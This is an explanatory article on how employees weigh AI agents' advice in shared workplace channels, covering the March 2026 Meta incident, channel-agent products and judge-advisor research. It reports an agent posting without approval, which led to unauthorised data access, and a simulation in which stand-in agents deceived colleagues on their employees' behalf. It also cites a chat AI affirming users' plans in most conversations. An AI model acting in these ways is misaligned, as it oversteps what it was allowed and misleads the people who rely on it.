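# How people weigh advice from AI agents posting in shared workplace channels

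## What happens when an AI agent answers a question in a workplace channel?

AI agents now answer questions in the chat tools and internal forums where colleagues discuss their work. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as posting a message, rather than only replying to one user in private. A shared channel is a space where several colleagues read and post, such as a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel. Someone who asks colleagues for help in a channel may get an answer from software and act on it without having chosen to consult a machine, as a chatbot user has. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people weigh advice from humans and from machines, but they have run few of their experiments in workplace channels, so it is unclear how far the findings apply there.

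### The incident at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. The Information first reported what followed, drawing on internal communications and an incident report. A software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, to analyse the question. The agent then posted a reply on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen that reply. An employee acted on the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data they weren't authorised to view. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity rating.

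Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. Clayton said the employee dealing with it was "fully aware" of talking to a bot, as a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply on the thread showed. Clayton also said the harm would not have occurred if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks".

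The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on where the fault lies. The Information stressed that the agent acted without approval, while Meta stressed that an engineer did not check the answer. Both can be right, because the agent's unapproved act was to post a wrong answer where people could use it, and the data became accessible only after a person followed the advice. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, which relays more of The Information's reporting, says Meta's internal report listed other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach.

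It is harder to establish who knew that the advice came from a machine. Clayton's phrase about the employee "interacting with the system" fits at least two people: the engineer who started the agent, and the colleague who asked the question and found a reply. Engadget identifies the colleague as the person who followed the advice. The Verge mentions only "an employee", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* mentions "a second employee". The mention of a reply on the thread fits the colleague somewhat better, since the engineer had been working with the agent away from the forum. If that reading is correct, the person who made the change knew that the advice came from a machine. If Clayton meant the engineer, the statement adds almost nothing, because the engineer had launched the agent, and it is not evidence of what the person who made the change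 believed.

On either reading, the post carried a label and someone followed the advice anyway. The Decoder also reports that the post was labeled as AI-generated. This kind of notice is an identity label, meaning it only identifies the author as an AI. The case shows that a label is not enough to make every reader check the advice, but a single case cannot show what the employee would have done without the footer. Measuring the effect of labels takes experiments with a comparison group.

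The Verge also noted that a human could have posted the same bad advice, but might have tested it further before sharing it. Colleagues who answer on a forum usually put some of their reputation behind the answer, and readers can reasonably take the effort of replying as weak evidence that the person had grounds for it. An agent's reply looks much the same but doesn't provide that evidence.

### Products that put agents in channels

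Meta's agent answered in public by mistake. Several products now do so by design.

The clearest example is Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic launched on 23 June 2026 and still described as in beta in later documentation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes how one instance of the company's Claude model joins a Slack channel and works with everyone there. Anyone can tag it with a request, see what it is working on, and continue a conversation that a colleague started. If an administrator switches on "ambient" behaviour, Claude also posts without being asked, flagging information that it rates as relevant and following up on threads that have gone quiet. Anthropic's own staff tag it to work through support tickets and find the causes of bugs, which is roughly the kind of technical question that started the trouble at Meta. Slack's general manager, Rob Seaman, called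 this arrangement "making AI multiplayer" in a statement to Reuters (*Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout*, 2026).

Anthropic was not the first company to pursue such agents. In September 2025, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft wanted an agent in every Teams channel, able to answer from the channel's earlier conversations, meetings and plans. OpenAI followed in April 2026 with workspace agents, which a team builds once and then shares. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one that the company's product team built to answer employees' questions in Slack channels proactively, with links to documentation. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*, whoever sets up such an agent decides whether it replies to all relevant messages or only when someone mentions it. The page also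 includes a warning that responses may be inaccurate, but the people who read the agent's answers may well not have seen it.

Newer releases make it quicker to act on an agent's answer. In August 2026 Slack launched Slack Code, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel. Constantin (2026), in *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel*, explains that when a user tags a coding agent, it opens a dedicated channel, and the team approves the work before it ships. The channel has separate tabs for the conversation, the plan, the code changes and a live preview, so readers can inspect more than the agent's prose. In November the IT monitoring company Virtana connected its agents to Teams and Slack for selected customers. Catugal (2026), in *Virtana brings AI observability agents to Teams, Slack*, reports that engineers can ask about a fault in a chat thread, review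 the affected services and approve a recommended fix without leaving the conversation. At Meta a person had to carry out the advice separately, which left at least some time to reconsider. Putting the recommendation and the approval in one thread leaves less time, although it can also put the evidence in the same place.

All of these descriptions come from vendors or from coverage of product launches, so they show what the products allow but not how carefully people read the answers.

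### How a machine-written answer reaches the reader

To judge an answer in a channel, a reader would want to know at least whether an AI wrote it and whether a competent person checked it before it was posted. How much of this the reader can see depends on how the answer reached the channel.

Claude Tag normally acts through its own accounts. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, its posts in a channel come from the Claude app, and its actions in other tools run under service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person. Anthropic explains in *Agent identity in Claude Tag* that several people may steer the agent at once, so no one person's permissions would be right every time. Because the posts come from the Claude app, readers can see that software wrote them. The name may be a weaker signal elsewhere. OpenAI lets the builder choose an agent's handle, and its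 launch page pictures a Slack agent named Sola, with the job title "Product Feedback Router".

Readers who know who wrote an answer may still be unable to check it. Claude's access in a channel depends on what an administrator has attached to that channel, so Claude can summarise a document that the person asking isn't allowed to open. A newer feature, described in Anthropic's *Personal connectors*, creates a similar problem. It lets Claude use an employee's own calendar, email or other tools to handle that employee's request in a channel. Everyone in the channel can read the result, but only the employee who asked can open the session that contains the detailed work. That employee can choose to review every result before it posts, or let results post directly unless an automatic check holds them back. The check looks for sensitive material such as passwords, pay records and legal advice,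 but not for mistakes. Anthropic's page describes no label showing the rest of the channel whether the employee reviewed a result before it posted.

**An employee's account.** An agent can also post under an employee's name. Slack runs a connector based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving AI systems access to other software, that lets an AI application send, schedule or draft messages with a user's authorisation. Redpanda's *Slack Managed MCP Server* (2026), the documentation for that company's own connector, then in beta, states that if each user logs in individually, the agent's messages "appear as the user, not as a shared bot". Colleagues see the same name whether the employee dictated the message word for word, approved a draft, or gave a one-line instruction without reviewing the result. Slack's overview of its connector describes logs that let administrators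 audit this activity, but no label for people reading the channel.

**A colleague who pastes the answer.** A person asks an AI in private and copies the reply into the channel. An older Anthropic app for Slack supported something similar, and Anthropic's *Using Claude in Slack* told users they could review all responses before sharing them with the team. The reader sees an ordinary post from a colleague, and learns about the AI only if the colleague mentions it or the style gives it away. But the colleague has at least had the chance to read the answer and discard it.

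Meta's agent was supposed to show its analysis only to the engineer. The Verge noted that it was unclear whether the engineer had meant to publish the answer. If the engineer had pasted the answer without reading it, the same wrong advice would have appeared under a human name, quite possibly with no disclaimer. Testing it first might have kept it from being posted at all.

**An agent that stands in for a named person** makes decisions for that person as well as posting through their account. The nearest evidence is a simulation in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), which built an artificial company workspace in Slack. Personal agents controlled the accounts and calendars of a four-person team and had to divide up its work. The employees had left only a broad instruction to handle the matter and not wait for approval. The agents of two data scientists, Alice and Carol, could learn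 from private messages that each refused to work with a colleague, Bob, after repeated harassment. One of the two had to be paired with Bob, and another agent kept asking in the channel for concrete reasons.

The researchers used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to run 140 agents in Alice's or Carol's position. Of these, 135 pursued the employee's wish to avoid Bob. Although nobody had told them to deceive, 107 of the 135 either made a false claim or presented a true consideration as if it were the actual reason. For example, an agent might argue that Alice was particularly well suited to the other task, although her own messages showed that she was unprepared for it.

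The figure of 107 is not an estimate of how often such agents mislead people at work, because Taraz and colleagues deliberately closed off most of the easy ways out. Every participant in the channel was an agent, so the experiment also cannot show whether human colleagues would have believed the excuses. It does demonstrate a problem specific to stand-ins. A reader who sees Alice's name will assume the reason is Alice's, but here it could be one she never gave and might have disowned.

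### Trust and reliance

The headline of ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes trust, but the article reports reliance: the engineer "followed flawed advice". Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating, and reliance is what a person does with the advice. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters here. A person can follow advice despite misgivings because the problem is urgent and no colleague has replied, or rate a tool highly and still test everything it produces. The press accounts don't report how the Meta engineer felt about the agent.

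Over-reliance means following advice more than its accuracy warrants, in particular when it is wrong, and under-reliance means following it less than its accuracy warrants, in particular by rejecting it when it is right. The engineer at Meta followed wrong advice, which was a case of over-reliance. Whether the engineer's general habit was unreasonable depends on how often the agent had been right before, and the press accounts give no figure for that.

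Whether to check an agent's answer also depends on what is at stake. A check that would catch an error is worthwhile when the expected loss from skipping it is greater than the effort it takes. The expected loss is the probability that the answer is wrong multiplied by the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Suppose an agent is right 98 times in 100 and a check takes ten minutes. If the question is where to find a form, and a wrong answer wastes five minutes, the expected loss is a tenth of a minute, so the check isn't worthwhile. If the question concerns access permissions, and a mistake takes 3,000 minutes of staff time to clean up, the expected loss is an hour, which justifies a ten-minute check. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone with a well-founded opinion of an agent could be right to act on one of its answers unchecked and wrong to do the same with another.

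A survey in which staff call the channel's bot unreliable is poor evidence that they check its answers. A label might lower their ratings of the bot without changing their behaviour, or the reverse. Experiments that record behaviour avoid this problem. They most often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

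## How is the weight people give to advice measured?

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists measure the weight of advice with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from another person, the advisor, and may revise the first answer. Later researchers trace the design to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995), and the usual way of scoring it to Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997). The formula is:

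weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer expects a data migration to take 40 hours, a colleague advises allowing 60, and the engineer settles on 48. The engineer has moved 8 of the 20 hours between the two estimates, so the advice has a weight of 0.4 and the first estimate has a weight of 0.6 in the final figure. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who settles halfway scores 0.5, and someone who adopts the advice scores 1.

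Some scores fall outside the range of 0 to 1. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative score, and one who overshoots it gets a score above 1. Researchers usually reset these scores to 0 and 1. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case is dropped from the analysis. Yet advice close to a judge's own view tends to raise the judge's confidence without changing the estimate, according to the review of earlier experiments in the thesis chapter *Context of advice*. An agent that agreed with an employee's risky plan in a channel could make the employee more confident in it, and the weight of advice would not measure this change.

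A score above zero can also reflect motives other than belief in the advice. Harvey and Fischer trained people to different levels on a task, then stopped giving feedback and offered them advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to refuse help completely. Judges took more advice from advisors with more experience than their own, which suggests they were trying to be accurate. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a wish to share responsibility for a serious error.

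Most of these experiments are small and rather artificial. In *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) cite the first study in Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) as a typical example. Students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, saw another person's guess for each, and answered again. They earned a bonus of one shekel (about 30 cents) for each estimate that was more accurate than average. They could not decline the advice or talk to the advisor.

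### How much weight the advice deserves

Whether the engineer's weight of 0.4 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the two estimates tend to be. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight for a simple case. They assume that neither person's estimates are systematically high or low, and that the two people's errors are independent and normally distributed.

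Call the judge's error variance (the average squared error) V<sub>J</sub> and the advisor's V<sub>A</sub>. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final estimate is

(1 − w)² V<sub>J</sub> + w² V<sub>A</sub>

and this is smallest when

w = V<sub>J</sub> / (V<sub>J</sub> + V<sub>A</sub>).

So the advice deserves more weight the less accurate the judge is. (Bednarik and Schultze print the formula for the weight on the judge's own estimate, which is 1 minus this one.)

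Suppose the errors in the engineer's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 hours, and those in the colleague's have one of 5 hours. The variances are 100 and 25, so the best weight on the colleague's advice is 100/125, or 0.8, and a weight of 0.4 is too low. If the standard deviations are swapped, the best weight is 25/125, or 0.2, and 0.4 is too high.

| Engineer's spread | Advisor's spread | Best weight | Final spread at best weight | Final spread at 0.4 | Final spread at 1 |
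|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5 hours | 0.8 | 4.5 hours | 6.3 hours | 5 hours |
| 5 hours | 10 hours | 0.2 | 4.5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |

Giving advice too much weight can do more harm than giving it too little. With the better advisor, an engineer who gives the advice a weight of 0.4 still reduces the spread from 10 hours to 6.3. With the worse advisor, that weight leaves the spread at 5 hours, the same as with no advice. In general, twice the best weight cancels the whole benefit of the advice, and any more makes the judge less accurate than no advice would. Too little weight only loses some of the gain, provided the assumptions hold.

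Averaging is a reasonable choice for judges who have no idea whether their own estimate or the advisor's is more accurate. By Bednarik and Schultze's formulas, it improves on the judge's own estimate as long as the advisor's error variance is less than three times the judge's. Weighting by relative skill works better still if the judge has a rough sense of the difference, but averaging is better if the judge badly misreads a small difference. Few people reading an agent's answer in a channel have seen a record of the agent's errors, and even fewer have kept a record of their own errors.

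Independence is the assumption I would expect to fail most often at work.

An agent that answers from a team's outdated documentation will repeat the mistakes of employees who learned from the same pages, and averaging the two answers cannot remove an error that both contain. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that contestants and their advisors also tended to err in the same direction on *Alle mot 1*, a Norwegian television game show in which contestants estimate quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours. Contestants could ask for an estimate from family and friends, celebrities, or viewers in their home town. The contestant and the advisor erred in opposite directions in only 30 of 147 cases, so the weight contestants gave the advice made almost no difference to their accuracy. Their average error would have been 22% of the response scale if they had always ignored the advice or always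 adopted it, and 21% if they had always averaged it with their own estimate.

### What people do on average

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.39. It was 0.32 when the advisor's description suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high-quality advice. The difference between low and neutral was not statistically reliable, so participants seem to have treated an unknown advisor much like a poor one.

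The description of the advisor was the only factor that independently predicted the weight people gave to advice across all the studies. The judges' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, although the studies included few children or older adults. Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of the combined analysis, which therefore can't show whether people ignore the quality of advice. The finding still suggests a risk that readers in a workplace channel will weigh an agent's advice by its name or job title, which may be most of what they know about it.

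When the description was neutral, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones such as forecasts. Many questions in a work channel are uncertain, like how long a job will take.

The figure of 0.39 is probably somewhat high. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and the habit of resetting negative scores to zero also raises the average. Sampling error explained almost none of the variation among the results, so the weight really did differ between experimental conditions, and the average can't simply be applied to a workplace.

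Many researchers compare the average weight with 0.5 and conclude that people show egocentric discounting, the tendency to give another person's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The comparison is fair only if the judge and advisor are equally accurate, and *Context of advice* points out that many studies never work out the right weight.

Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, avoided the problem by designing a task in which the best weight was known. In their first study, 83 German university students estimated the annual rainfall of 72 Asian cities. For each city, the student had between zero and five imperfect measurements, and a simulated colleague had between zero and five others of the same precision. Students saw how many measurements the colleague's estimate was based on. The best weight to give that estimate was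 the colleague's share of all the measurements.

When the student and the colleague had the same number, the best weight was 0.50 and students gave 0.44. When the student had none and the colleague had at least one, the best weight was 1.00 and students gave 0.89, so they still put some weight on their own guesses. This is clean evidence of egocentric discounting, but it also shows that the discount can be small. If a judge gives a weight of 0.44 to an equally accurate advisor every time, the error variance of the final estimate is only about 1% higher than with the best weight.

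People can also give advice too much weight in the same kind of experiment. *Context of advice* describes work by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which judges received numbers labeled as coming from a random number generator. The right weight was zero, but the numbers moved the judges' estimates about as much as advice from people without a high expertise rating did. Egocentric discounting of good advice therefore doesn't necessarily stop people from giving too much weight to worthless advice.

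### Why people discount advice

The best-known explanation for why people discount advice, proposed by Yaniv and Kleinberger, is that judges know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the advisor's. If this fully explained the discount, an agent could avoid much of it by posting its reasoning along with its answer, but the evidence is against this. According to *Context of advice*, Trouche and colleagues secretly swapped the two estimates, so that judges saw their own figure as the advice and the advisor's as their own. Judges favoured whichever figure they believed was theirs. If their reasons had been decisive, they should have favoured the figure they had actually produced. Schultze and Chen's students also knew roughly how their colleague had reached an estimate, and they still discounted it.

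Harvey and Harries swapped the labels on estimates and found that judges stayed close to the figure labelled as their own, whether or not it was. This also counts against anchoring, in which a number influences a person's later estimates just because they saw it first.

Overconfidence is a better explanation for why people discount advice. Confident judges take less advice, and people take more when a task is hard. Yet Soll and Mannes found that judges gave advice less weight than their own ratings of the advisor's relative ability would have justified if correct.

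*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 articles, adds several possible social and emotional reasons why people give advice too little weight. They may expect to regret changing their minds if the advice turns out to be bad, or fear that relying on others will make them look incompetent. They may also not realise how much accuracy they would gain by combining two independent opinions.

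Trouche and colleagues suggest why people might have a habit of discounting advice. Advisors sometimes want something other than what is best for the person they advise, so being wary by default protects people from manipulation. *Context of advice* extends the argument to honest advisors, who may know less about the situation, put less effort into the question, or misunderstand it. On this view, a judge who discounts a good estimate in the laboratory is applying a habit that makes sense elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain what happens in the judge's mind, and it would be hard to refute with a single experiment.

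How much we should expect people to discount an AI agent's advice depends on which of these explanations is right. People might be less wary of an agent because it has no rival career to protect, but it can easily misunderstand a question or lack the background to it. Since no explanation has prevailed, experiments have to measure the discount for AI advice directly.

### What an average can hide

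Ten employees have an average weight of 0.4 if each moves 40% of the way toward an agent's answer, or if six ignore the answer and four adopt it completely. The second case is much more worrying if the answer is a dangerous instruction, because four people have carried it out.

Real judges often behave more like the second group. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe peaks at no movement and at full adoption, with some judges in between. They argue that the average is low largely because some people don't move at all. Their model therefore has two steps. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and a judge who compromises then decides how far to move.

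Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, judges compromised most often, and full adoption was fairly rare. The mix varied a good deal, though, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

How much advice improves accuracy also depends on how many people combine the two estimates and how many choose one. Suppose judges and their advisors are equally accurate and make independent errors. If every judge moves 39% of the way toward the advice, the error variance falls by almost half. If 39% of judges adopt the advice and the rest ignore it, the average weight is still 0.39, but expected accuracy doesn't improve, because each judge has picked one of two equally accurate estimates.

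### Yes-or-no answers

Much workplace advice can't be partly followed. For example, an employee either runs a suggested command or doesn't. For such decisions, researchers can record a person's first answer, show them the advice, record their final answer, and look at the cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed.

| First answer | Advice | Judge switches | Judge keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
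| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of people who switch when they were right and the advice was wrong. The under-reliance rate is the share who don't switch when they were wrong and the advice was right. An overall rate of agreement with the advice would mix the two.

Both rates are necessary because an intervention that improves one can worsen the other. In a hypothetical set of 100 disagreements between employees and an agent, the agent is right in 80. Employees switch to the agent's answer in 50% of the cases where it is wrong and 80% of the cases where it is right. That produces 10 errors from over-reliance and 16 from under-reliance, for a total of 26. If a stern warning cuts those switching rates to 20% and 60%, errors from over-reliance fall to 4, but errors from under-reliance rise to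 32, for a total of 36. An experiment that tested only wrong advice would measure only the fall in over-reliance, so the warning would look like a success. The warning might still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one.

Some evidence suggests that people discount advice less when making choices than when making estimates. Kämmer and colleagues report that people frequently adopted advice in betting games, on maths problems and in hypothetical management decisions. In one study by Leong and Zaki, participants predicting whether a stock would rise or fall relied on advisors more than the advisors' track records justified. The discounting found in numerical estimates may therefore be a poor guide to whether an employee will follow an instruction in a channel.

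### When the person asking has no first estimate

People often post a question in a channel because they have no answer of their own. The weight of advice can't be calculated without a first estimate, and asking for one would change the behaviour the researcher wants to observe. Kämmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who had not made an estimate ended up closer to the advice than people who had. Standard judge-advisor experiments, which ask for a first estimate, may therefore understate how far people follow answers in a channel.

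People can have an opinion without recording an estimate, however. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked students to estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Some students knew the food and gave their own estimate before seeing five others. The rest saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they couldn't form their own view. The students who didn't know the food were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76, because they weighed the estimates more evenly. They were also less confident.

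In a second study, the researchers didn't ask for a first estimate. The group told the name of the food again had an average error of 76 calories, against 66 for the group that saw only a letter. Knowing the question was apparently enough for people to form a hunch and favour the advice that fitted it. An engineer who asks a channel about a fault may have a similar hunch, even if the post doesn't mention it. But the students could compare six opinions, which an employee who gets a single reply from an agent can't do.

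Heavy reliance on advice can be reasonable for a person who has no idea of the answer. Schultze and Chen's students should have adopted their colleague's estimate completely when they had no measurements, because their only alternative was to guess. An employee can usually test the answer or ask someone else. When an employee who knew nothing fully adopts an agent's answer, that is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, and whether they skipped a check worth making is a better test.

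Channel users, unlike most laboratory judges, have also asked for the advice. So had the contestants on *Alle mot 1*, who had up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) at stake and gave advice an average weight of 0.58. They ignored the advice completely in 12% of responses, compared with 25% to 60% in the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite, and adopted it completely in 22%, compared with 2% to 13%. The stakes may not explain the difference, because contestants with more money riding on the final round gave advice no more weight than those with less. The contestants were also on television, face to face with some of their advisors, and answering very odd questions. With 49 contestants and no comparison group, the study can't separate these possible causes.

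Kämmer and colleagues found that field researchers studying organisations mostly ask managers how often they seek advice and from whom, which doesn't measure how far the advice changed their judgments. A better experiment for a workplace channel would be to randomly give some employees a correct answer, some a wrong one and some none, and then record what they did. If 40% made a particular mistake after a wrong answer recommended it, and 25% made it with no answer at all, the advice would have raised the error rate by 15 percentage points. Employees wouldn't need to give an estimate before seeing the advice, but the comparison can't identify which of them would have made the mistake anyway.

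## Do people weigh AI advice more or less than human advice?

Experiments have produced both answers. In some, people choose a less accurate person's forecasts over an algorithm's, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In others, people give the same advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm, which is called algorithm appreciation. The result depends largely on whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes and whose judgment they compare it with.

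Much of this research predates the wide use of language models, and the algorithms it tested were mostly formulas that produced a number. Two 2026 experiments on AI assistants found no reliable difference in how people behaved when given AI or human advice, although neither rules out a difference.

### Two older findings

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments where a statistical model forecast better than people did. In the first, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, some made 15 forecasts and saw their own results, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts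 or their own for ten more students.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who saw both the model's and the human forecaster's results, although 83% of them, across the five experiments, had seen the model do better. Rejecting the model cost participants money. In the first experiment, its forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

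Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by saying that people lose confidence in a model faster than in their own forecasts. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without results and 2.47 after seeing only their own, which was not a statistically significant drop. Yet the model was more accurate, missing by an average of about 23 percentiles, compared with about 27 for the participants.

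The result held when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also held when participants chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain it.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. Before seeing any results, they had only the experimenters' description of it as sophisticated, and its typical miss of 23 percentiles may well have disappointed them. But they were wrong to choose a forecaster who was even less accurate.

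In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured how much weight people gave to advice instead of asking them to make an all-or-nothing choice. In each of the first three experiments, all participants saw the same advice, and only the description of its source differed.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight if described as an algorithm's | Weight if described as other people's |
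|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice, the opposite of what happened.

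The human advisors in these experiments were strangers, though, and participants had no reason to think they knew much about the question. In a workplace channel, the alternative to an agent's answer is often one from a colleague who maintains the relevant system. The weights in the table don't show that employees would favour the agent over that colleague.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. An estimate from one equally skilled stranger should get a weight of about 0.5, and an average of 314 such estimates should get nearly 1. Participants therefore under-relied on both, and by a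 wider margin on the algorithm.

### How both findings can hold

Participants in Logg and colleagues' studies never learned how accurate the algorithm was. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants turned against the model only after seeing its results. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen any results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. The same person could therefore give an algorithm extra weight at first and abandon it after seeing it make mistakes.

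The experiments also differed in what they compared the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to let the algorithm determine their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself, which also leads people to discount advice from other people.

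An employee who ignores an agent's answer might have ignored the same answer from a colleague. Giving AI advice little weight is therefore evidence of algorithm aversion only if comparable people give more weight to human advice of the same quality.

### AI assistants as advisors

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) made that comparison in a setting closer to office work. As part of a university course, 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. The game described their advice as coming from a company AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written all the advice in advance, so the experiment tested reactions to these descriptions, not to a real language model's output.

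They calculated the weight of advice in two ways, which put the three advisors in opposite orders.

| Advisor | Single weight fitted to all rounds | Average of participants' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The two columns differ because the first weights each round by the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice, which gives large disagreements more influence. Suppose one participant starts 10 units from the advice and moves 10% of the way toward it, while another starts 100 units away and moves 70%. Their average weight is 0.40, but the single weight that best fits both is 0.69.

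Neither column is enough to rank the advisors. The 95% confidence intervals in the first overlap heavily (0.42 to 0.79 for the company AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert), and none of the differences in the second was statistically reliable. Each advisor also appeared alone in only two rounds, always in the same order and with different questions, so even a clear difference might have come from the questions.

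When the company AI and the personal AI both gave advice, participants put a weight of 0.37 on the company AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. The two AIs' combined weight was 0.65, the same as the fitted weight of the company AI when it advised alone. This suggests that adding a second AI reduced the weight participants put on the first but not the weight they put on their own forecast, although the questions differed in this comparison too.

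Liu and Sinchaisri also tested a company AI that offset the personal AI's error. If the right answer was 500 and the personal AI recommended 540, the company AI recommended 460. Anyone who averaged the two recommendations and ignored their own forecast would have been exactly right. Participants' final forecasts still missed by an average of 24.9 units, compared with 30.3 when the company AI gave unadjusted advice. The difference was not statistically reliable. Participants had still given some weight to their first forecasts, which also contained errors.

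All these weights are for advice that appeared on the screen automatically. In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. With a four-character code they got it about half the time, and 20 of the 69 didn't get it in any of the ten rounds that required a code. An agent's post in a channel is more like the automatic case, because colleagues see it without doing anything.

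### Preferring AI advice and acting on it

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a real language model and live conversations in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

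Participants rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisors, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But there was no statistically reliable difference in the average amount they planned to donate after talking to the AI (£25.80), after talking to a person (£28.30) or without advice (£30.40).

The ratings may reflect the effort put into the advice as much as its source. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote about 65. Only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed they had one. When Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did, they still found a gap in the main ratings and no difference in donations.

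The experiment can't show that people admire AI advice and then ignore it, because the advisors who suggested a sum recommended almost the same amount, averaging £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. Similar advice would lead to similar donations even if people followed one kind of advisor more closely than the other.

Many advisors also gave people little reason to change their minds. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and neither kind of advisor openly challenged it in more than 3%. The amount people planned to give beforehand strongly predicted the amount they chose. The reported estimates are also too imprecise to rule out that the AI reduced donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

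A decision about donating has no correct answer, so these results can't show whether people relied on the advice too much or too little. Technical questions in a workplace channel usually have a correct answer, and the person asking often has no plan for the advisor to endorse. An agent's answer could easily influence that person more than the advice influenced these donations.

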